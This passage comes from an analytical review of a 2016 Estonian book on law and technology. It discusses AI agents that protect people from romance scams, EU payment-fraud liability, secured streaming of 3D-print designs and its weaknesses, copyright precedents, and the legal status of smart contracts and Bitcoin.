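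A guardian can also watch the offender. Schneier on Security's *LLM-Based Social Engineering Scams* (2026) describes how OpenAI disrupted a group from Cambodia that used ChatGPT to run dating personas and then offer its targets fraudulent investments. An AI company can see many of a gang's conversations, rather than only the one visible to an agent on a victim's computer. But the gang can switch to a model running on its own machines.

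### Who should make websites act

Norta and colleagues consider three ways to bring agents into use. The law could require certain websites to run them and prevent users from switching them off, but the authors call this impractical and too coercive. The law could instead free a company from responsibility for fraud on its site if it had installed agents. Or it could leave the decision to websites and users, perhaps with some self-regulation.

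They prefer voluntary use, with warnings that each user can adjust, because otherwise people would become "system slaves". Yet they also say that people may need an agent they cannot ignore, and they worry that only those who are already suspicious would choose to use one. They do not resolve this conflict, which is the central difficulty with their proposal. A reasonable compromise would be to switch the agent on by default and let users turn it off, which would protect people who never look at their settings without forcing anyone to keep it.

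The discussion of websites' share of responsibility draws on older defamation cases. In *Byrne v. Deane* (1937), English judges accepted that a golf club could be responsible for a notice someone else had put on its wall, if the club chose to leave it there. In later internet cases, the main questions were whether a website knew about the material, could remove it and failed to do so.

EU lawmakers have since chosen a similar test for fraud. In November 2025, the European Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation. According to Linklaters, an online platform that was told about fraudulent content and failed to remove it will have to compensate payment providers that have reimbursed defrauded customers. Finextra reports that large platforms and search engines will be able to advertise financial services only for authorised firms. The Parliament's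 economic committee approved the rules in May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). In *RegRally Insights* (2026), Ecovis expects them to apply about 21 months after official publication.

The EU regulation will penalize a website for ignoring a warning, whereas the liability relief considered in the paper would reward one for installing a tool. The EU's approach has the advantage that a company cannot escape responsibility by installing a poor detector.

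The regulation would do less for someone who believed the general. As PYMNTS explains, payment providers must refund customers in full when a fraudster has impersonated the provider and the customer reports the fraud. The victim of a false lover would probably have to rely on another rule, which the European Parliament describes, that a provider covers losses if it failed to put appropriate fraud prevention in place. The platform's liability also depends on a report, and people in the middle of a romance scam rarely know that they have anything to report. The regulation gives platforms a reason to remove fake profiles and advertisements, but it leaves private conversations largely without the guardian that the paper called for.

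### Printing without handing over the file

The second proposal protects designers' work from being copied. In *Intellectual Property Protection of 3D Printing Using Secured Streaming*, Sepp, Vedeshin and Dutt explain why a stolen design is worth more than it used to be. They estimate that a thief would have needed about two years to start making a product from paper drawings, and about half a year from an early digital design. A file for a 3D printer contains everything the machine needs, so a thief could be selling the product within days.

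The paper divides a design's life into seven steps: the idea, the digital design, making it printable, preparing it for manufacture, finding a facility, printing it and using the finished object. Between these steps, people send the file by email or carry it on a memory stick, and anyone who receives it can keep a copy. A confidentiality agreement may support a claim for damages, but it cannot retrieve a file that has leaked. Conventional copy protection encrypts the file and gives the customer a key, but once the customer unlocks the file, copies can spread without limit.

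Streaming services for music and films avoid giving users a file, but the authors think 3D printing needs stricter protection. Someone who records a song from a stream gains little because a subscription is cheap, but someone who records a print stream can manufacture the product. Errors are also more serious in 3D printing. A film can lose a few frames, but missing data can ruin a printed part or damage the printer.

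The proposed solution is secured streaming, which sends the design to the printer in protected pieces so that the user never holds a complete file. One group of servers splits the design into thousands of segments and encrypts each with its own key, and another group stores the keys. When a customer orders a print, a temporary streaming server receives a segment and its key, decrypts the segment, re-encrypts it differently and sends it to the printer. A module in or beside the printer decodes it. The code changes constantly, and the module keeps only the latest two or three versions, so nobody should be able to replay a recording of the stream half a minute later. The designer can sell permission to print an object once.

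The authors say that an intruder would have to compromise more than one type of server. But by their own description, every segment passes through the streaming server in readable form, so an intruder who controlled that server during a print could collect the segments one by one. Fabbaloo, a 3D printing blog, noted another weakness in a similar service, Secured3D: someone might intercept the unencrypted instructions at the printer. The authors recognise this danger and prefer a decoding chip inside the printer, but most printers at the time received their instructions through an ordinary USB cable.

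Secure streaming does not stop a buyer from copying the printed object. Sepp, Vedeshin and Dutt acknowledge that the buyer can scan it or take it apart, and that their system does not cover its delivery and use. A surface scan may miss the internal structure of an engine part, but it captures most of what matters in a figurine. Streaming therefore protects decorative objects least, and the authors expect these to be the most common subject of copyright disputes over home printing. Inventors at the University of California demonstrated that a printer's sound, heat, movement and power use can reveal information about the object during printing.

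Vedeshin co-founded the company behind 3DPrinterOS, a cloud system for 3D printers that the chapter presents as an example of the technology. His stake in the company is a reason for some caution about the chapter's security claims, as is the lack of any reported attempt by outsiders to break the system. Others have found the general idea useful. According to 3D Printing Industry, the UK's Strategic Command tested DEFEND3D, a service that streams instructions to distant printers. Ghazi Asgar, Reddy and Bukkapatnam (2025) developed a version for clients and manufacturers who do not trust each other. The client streams pieces of the design, and software at the factory translates them into instructions for the factory's machine, so the manufacturer can keep its methods secret too.

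### What the copyright cases protect

The legal half of the chapter asks whether copyright owners could stop the spread of 3D printers, and uses three earlier disputes to argue that they could not:

| Case | Device | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *Sony* (US, 1984) | Betamax video recorder | Sony was not liable for customers' infringements, because people could lawfully record a programme to watch later |
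| *Amstrad* (UK, 1988) | Double cassette deck that copied tapes at twice normal speed | Amstrad was not liable, because it did not control what buyers copied |
| *Diamond* (US, 1999) | Rio portable MP3 player | The player fell outside a law on digital recorders, because it copied files from a computer's hard drive |

The comparison with printers is persuasive, since they too have many lawful uses. But these cases protected companies that sold machines, and did not make all copying by their customers lawful. So a designer may have good claims against thousands of people who copy at home, but no practical way to pursue them. Streaming is supposed to solve this problem.

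The authors also discuss a proposal for a special copyright-like right in printed objects. Designers would not have to work out whether copyright or design law applied, but critics fear that the right would protect useful objects almost as a patent does, without requiring them to be new. The authors conclude that lawmakers should perhaps leave the industry alone for as long as possible. This fits the editors' view that a particular invention should not lead to new legal principles.

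The authors warn, though only briefly, that strict copy protection on top of copyright could hold back innovation. In *Sony*, the court weighed the owners' rights against the public's interest in using the recorder. A streaming system, by contrast, enforces the number of prints that the owner has chosen, even if the law would allow the customer another. The authors describe one exception, in which a customer whose print has failed sends a photograph to a support desk and receives permission to try again. The company makes that decision, and the customer has no obvious way to appeal.

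The same control could create a legal risk for the company. Amstrad won partly because it had no control over its machines after selling them. A platform that authorises every print might therefore find it harder to deny responsibility when a customer uploads and prints someone else's design.

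## Smart contracts, and how later scholars have used the book

A smart contract is a program that carries out the terms of an arrangement. It often runs on a blockchain, a record of transactions that many computers maintain jointly without a central keeper. In the foreword to Kerikmäe and Rull's book, Schafer connects the idea to 3D printing. He asks how a German designer would pay to have a design printed in Estonia for an Australian customer. He suggests a smart contract that pays in a cryptocurrency, a digital currency secured by cryptography.

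The customer could pay the designer in the same way. Suppose the price is ten units of such a currency. The customer sends them to the program, which holds them until the printer reports that it has finished the object, and then pays the designer. If no report arrives within a week, the program refunds the customer. No bank has to approve the payment, and neither side has to trust the other to pay or refund.

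Schafer compares smart contracts to a vending machine, which weighs a coin and releases a bottle of Coke without human help. The comparison fits payment well but delivery less well, because a vending machine contains the bottle, whereas the program has to rely on what the printer reports. In the chapter "Smart Contracts", Merit Kõlvart, Margus Poola and Addi Rull point out that a program can easily withhold payment until delivery, but that it is much harder for it to detect whether the seller delivered the wrong item or a defective one.

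### How a blockchain records the payment

Anyone can copy a digital file, so a dishonest buyer could try to spend the same digital coin twice. Kaido Künnapas, a Tallinn lawyer who wrote the chapter on Bitcoin, compares this to a debtor who signs one certificate of debt and sends it to several people. Banks prevent double spending by keeping the accounts themselves. Bitcoin's inventor, who used the name Satoshi Nakamoto, replaced the bank with a public list of payments.

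Computers on the network gather recent payments into a block. Each block includes a short code calculated from the previous one, which links the blocks in order. Adding a block takes a lot of computation. Anyone who altered an old payment would have to redo the work for that block and every later one, and overtake the rest of the network as it kept adding more. This makes fraud difficult and honest mistakes hard to undo.

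Ethereum, a later blockchain, also runs general-purpose programs. Kõlvart and her co-authors describe the basic rule of a digital token on Ethereum as subtracting some units from A and giving them to B if A had enough and approved the transfer. The conditions in the printing sale would be more rules of this kind.

### Revolution or evolution?

Künnapas argues that Bitcoin and smart contracts are less revolutionary than their supporters believe, and that existing law can accommodate them without a new "decentralised" kind of law. His evidence comes mainly from tax and money laundering, where governments had the most reason to act. Each authority had classified bitcoin to suit its own task. In 2014, Estonia's tax board decided that dealing in bitcoin was subject to value-added tax, while Britain's tax authority exempted the exchange of bitcoin for ordinary currency.

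Bitcoin only partly fitted existing definitions of money. EU law defined electronic money as a claim on its issuer, and bitcoin has no issuer. Economists say money serves as a means of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value. Künnapas thinks bitcoin performs the first two functions but doubts the third, because its price was so unstable. He still considers it close to state currency, since both depend on people's trust. That comparison leaves out that a state also collects taxes in its currency and has a central bank to manage it.

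Künnapas treats the tax question as open, noting that a Swedish court had referred it to the EU's Court of Justice. But in October 2015, before the book appeared, the Court of Justice exempted exchanges between bitcoin and ordinary currency under a 2006 directive, because people used bitcoin only as a means of payment. The chapter was out of date on this point, but the judgment supports its argument, since the judges applied an old exemption to a new kind of currency.

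He also favoured regulating businesses that exchange bitcoin, but not direct dealings between users. The EU has largely taken this approach. It extended its anti-money-laundering rules to exchanges in 2018, and its 2023 regulation on crypto-assets covers companies that issue or trade them but not services that operate without an intermediary.

The treatment of bitcoin in private law was less settled. Under Estonian law, a buyer who accepts defective goods can reduce the price in proportion to the defect. Künnapas asks whether a court should calculate the reduction in bitcoin or in euros. Suppose a buyer pays one bitcoin, then worth €400, for goods worth a fifth less because of a defect, and bitcoin later doubles in value. A refund of 0.2 bitcoin is now worth €160, while a fifth of the original price in euros is €80. Contract law can accommodate either method, but the choice between them still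 has to be made.

Künnapas's argument about smart contracts is harder to accept. In an ordinary contract, a party can refuse to perform and pay damages instead. In a self-executing sale of land, the code would instruct the bank to move the money and the land register to record the new owner, and neither party could stop it. Künnapas recognises that programmers cannot foresee every event that might excuse a party from performing, such as a natural disaster. He suggests that the law might have to give up some of the remedies now available after performance, and he expects smart contracts to weaken consumer protection because code is less flexible than law.

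This conclusion does not follow. If an exception is hard to write into a program, that is a reason to keep a remedy outside the program. The conclusion is also hard to reconcile with his claim that existing law can accommodate the technology, and with the editors' thesis that technology should serve values people already hold.

### When code becomes a contract

Kõlvart, Poola and Rull start from contract law and conclude, more modestly, that a smart contract is usually a tool that performs part of a legal contract, such as the payment. It can be a legal contract in its own right only if it meets the same requirements as any other.

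"Smart Contracts" compares Estonian law with several international sets of rules and identifies two main requirements for a contract: the parties must intend to be legally bound, and their agreement must be definite enough for a court to enforce. Courts judge intention by how a reasonable person would understand what someone said or did, so a private reservation does not count. The law usually prescribes no particular form, so people can make a contract by email, by conduct or, in principle, through code. The agreement need not settle every detail, but according to the chapter, it is hard to imagine a contract that does not indicate what kind of goods or services it covers.

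In the printing sale, the customer and designer would have to agree on the object, the price and the use of the program. If only one of them knew that software would release the money, the program would not be part of their contract. The authors recommend the International Chamber of Commerce's eTerms 2004, standard terms by which businesses agree that automated messages can bind them. These terms help prove intention but do not cover the substance of the bargain.

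The chapter also rejects the idea, which it attributes to IT professionals, that smart contracts can operate outside any jurisdiction. Access to a court is a fundamental right, and automatic performance does not remove it. This is convincing as a statement of law, but the right's practical value depends on whether the claimant can find the other party.

"Smart Contracts" is less persuasive on who makes the offer. It starts from the rule that an advertisement to the public is normally an invitation to make offers. A shop that advertises a lamp can still refuse to sell it, because the customer makes the offer and the shop decides whether to accept. The chapter argues that someone who publishes goods and prices through a smart contract is probably in the same position as the shop. But a seller whose published program delivers automatically on payment no longer has a chance to refuse.

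English law has a closer precedent in *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a case about a ticket machine at a car park. Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes the offer by presenting the machine as ready to take money, and that the customer accepts by using it. On that view, Schafer's vending machine is a better analogy for a published smart contract than the shop window. The choice of analogy determines whose terms apply and when the parties become bound.

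The chapter's treatment of "smart property" has a similar problem. The term refers to property that people control digitally, such as a car with an electronic immobiliser, and the authors say that software controls the right of ownership itself. The person who controls property usually owns it, but a thief who obtains the private key can transfer the property without owning it. The law is most useful in cases like this, where the person in control is not the owner.

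### When the code runs and the contract fails

A program can fully carry out a contract that has no legal force. The customer in the printing sale might be a child, or the object might be an illegal weapon. Under most European legal systems, someone who receives a payment without a valid contract generally has to return it. A court cannot rewrite the blockchain, but it can order the designer to send ten units back in a new transaction. This works if the designer has a known name, assets and an address within the court's reach.

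The people who run a blockchain can occasionally reverse a transaction themselves. In 2016, an attacker exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts on Ethereum, and diverted about $50 million. Most of the network's users agreed to change the ledger so that investors could recover their money, while a minority refused and continued the old version as a separate currency. Users will not organise such a vote over a loss as small as a failed 3D print.

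Mistakes are more difficult when software makes the contract, because courts ask what the parties knew. In 2017, a fault at Quoine, a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, led to trades with a program run by the firm B2C2 at about 250 times the market price. Quoine cancelled the trades, and in 2020 Singapore's highest court held that this broke its contract with B2C2. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the software, and found that the programmer was not aware that the other side would be trading under a mistake. The trades took place on a private exchange, not through a smart contract on a blockchain, but the reasoning would suit smart contracts too. It also means an obviously absurd price may stand if nobody was watching when the software accepted it.

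In 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a term in a standard contract for renting electric car batteries was unfair and therefore invalid. The term let the rental company block recharging remotely after ending the contract. A company that wants its property back normally has to sue, but remote blocking means the driver has to sue to get the car working again. Smart contracts can shift the burden of suing in the same way, even when the code does exactly what the written terms promised. Künnapas expected consumer law to give way to automatic enforcement, but in this case consumer law prevailed.

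### Contracts that people can use

Maria Claudia Solarte-Vasquez, Natalia Järv and Katrin Nyman-Metcalf take the approach of proactive law, a movement that uses law to prevent disputes and help people reach their goals. They trace it to the American lawyer Louis Brown, who promoted "preventive law" in the 1950s, and to later work on mediation and negotiation. Because going to court is expensive for small cross-border purchases, they argue that a good contract should make a dispute less likely.

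They call their method "transactional design". It covers the whole relationship, from the first negotiation to the last payment, and automation is optional. They use "smart contracting" in this broad sense, which is easily confused with smart contracts. They are wary of smart contracts, and warn that fully automated agreements may require more trust in machines than people can safely give.

The method borrows three measures from the study of how people use computers, and applies them to contracts:

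| Measure | In a computer system | In a contract |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | How much effort does a task take? | Can the parties easily read the text and find what they need? |
| Effectiveness | Can users complete the task? | Is the text complete, and does it help the parties reach agreement? |
| Satisfaction | Do users find the system agreeable? | Do the parties understand the terms, agree with them and keep to them? |

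For contracts, the authors put efficiency first, because people can hardly agree to terms they cannot read. They suggest plain language, consistent layout and perhaps several layers of detail for beginners and experts. In the printing sale, the first screen might show that payment is automatic, what happens if the print fails and whom to contact.

They are more cautious about replacing words with pictures. A flowchart can show the order of events, but few legal symbols have a settled meaning, and two readers may interpret an icon differently. This caution is sensible because even a picture that everyone finds clear could misstate an obligation.

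The main difficulty is the claim that making contracts more usable leads people to comply with them. The authors expect people who understand a contract and helped to shape it to keep their promises willingly. That may be true of two companies planning a long project, but it applies poorly to online purchases, where one side writes standard terms and the other clicks to accept. The authors briefly exempt standard forms from part of their argument. A pleasant design could even make a bad bargain easier to accept. The authors also report no experiment of their own comparing ordinary contracts with redesigned ones.

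Smart contracts add a further problem, because the code the computer follows may differ from what the customer reads on the screen. Improving the screen does not ensure that the two match.

### The EU's rule and its proposed deletion

EU lawmakers addressed this mismatch, in a limited area, in Article 36 of the Data Act, a 2023 regulation on access to data that has applied since September 2025. The article covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. For example, a factory might share readings from its machines with a repair company, with a program releasing the data after each payment. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, lists the main requirements for those who sell or deploy such programs:

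- strong controls on who can access the program;
- an archive of its transactions and code;
- a way to stop or interrupt it safely;
- consistency between the program and the agreement it carries out.

The third requirement partly addresses Künnapas's worry about code that nobody can stop, and the fourth supports Kõlvart and her co-authors' view that the program serves the agreement. The article does not cover the printing sale, which does not involve sharing data.

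The European Commission has proposed deleting Article 36 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes meant to simplify EU digital law. The European Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) reproduces the Commission's reasons: key terms such as "robustness" have no clear definition, common technical standards do not exist, and a stopping mechanism may be incompatible with public blockchains whose records nobody can change. Frankfurt School (2026) also supports deletion because it considers the provision unworkable.

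The objection about unclear terms is strong, because a small company cannot easily show that it meets a standard nobody has written. The technical objection is weaker. Before publishing a smart contract, a programmer can include a pause function that blocks further transactions but leaves the old record in place. The main drawback is that the other users must trust whoever controls this function, and many people chose blockchains to avoid that kind of trust.

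In his draft opinion, Brando Benifei opposes deleting the article. He accepts that the law is uncertain but warns that removing the article would leave a regulatory gap in automated data sharing. Ordinary contract law would still apply, so the gap would be narrower than he suggests. Even so, a stopping mechanism might prevent some of a data leak, whereas a court can order compensation only afterwards. Clearer definitions and standards would answer the best objection to the article and keep that protection.

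The rule remains in force for now. On 21 October, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' position on the package. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes negotiations with the Parliament as still to come. The Parliament has also had difficulty reaching a common position. *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reports that talks within the Parliament paused after divisions in its largest group, the European People's Party.

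### After the book

The book appears to have no published reviews. Some of its contributors continued to work on its ideas. In 2017 Norta, Vedeshin, Poola and Rull, with others, wrote a white paper for Agrello, an Estonian start-up, which proposed software agents to help people manage legally binding contracts on a blockchain. The paper combined two subjects that the book had covered in separate chapters.

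Kerikmäe turned to artificial intelligence. He and Evelin Pärn-Lee wrote about the legal dilemmas of Estonia's AI strategy. In *Legal Person- or Agenthood of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2020), he, Peeter Müürsepp and colleagues asked whether AI should have its own legal status, and recalled earlier disputes over the status of slaves and indigenous peoples. Like the 2016 book, the paper started from legal categories older than the technology. But the question was new for him, because the book had treated technology as a tool and discussed only how people should use it.

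An expert group on AI had considered the same question for Estonia's government. It reported in 2019 that AI systems were and would remain human tools, and that the company or public body using one should be responsible for what the system did.
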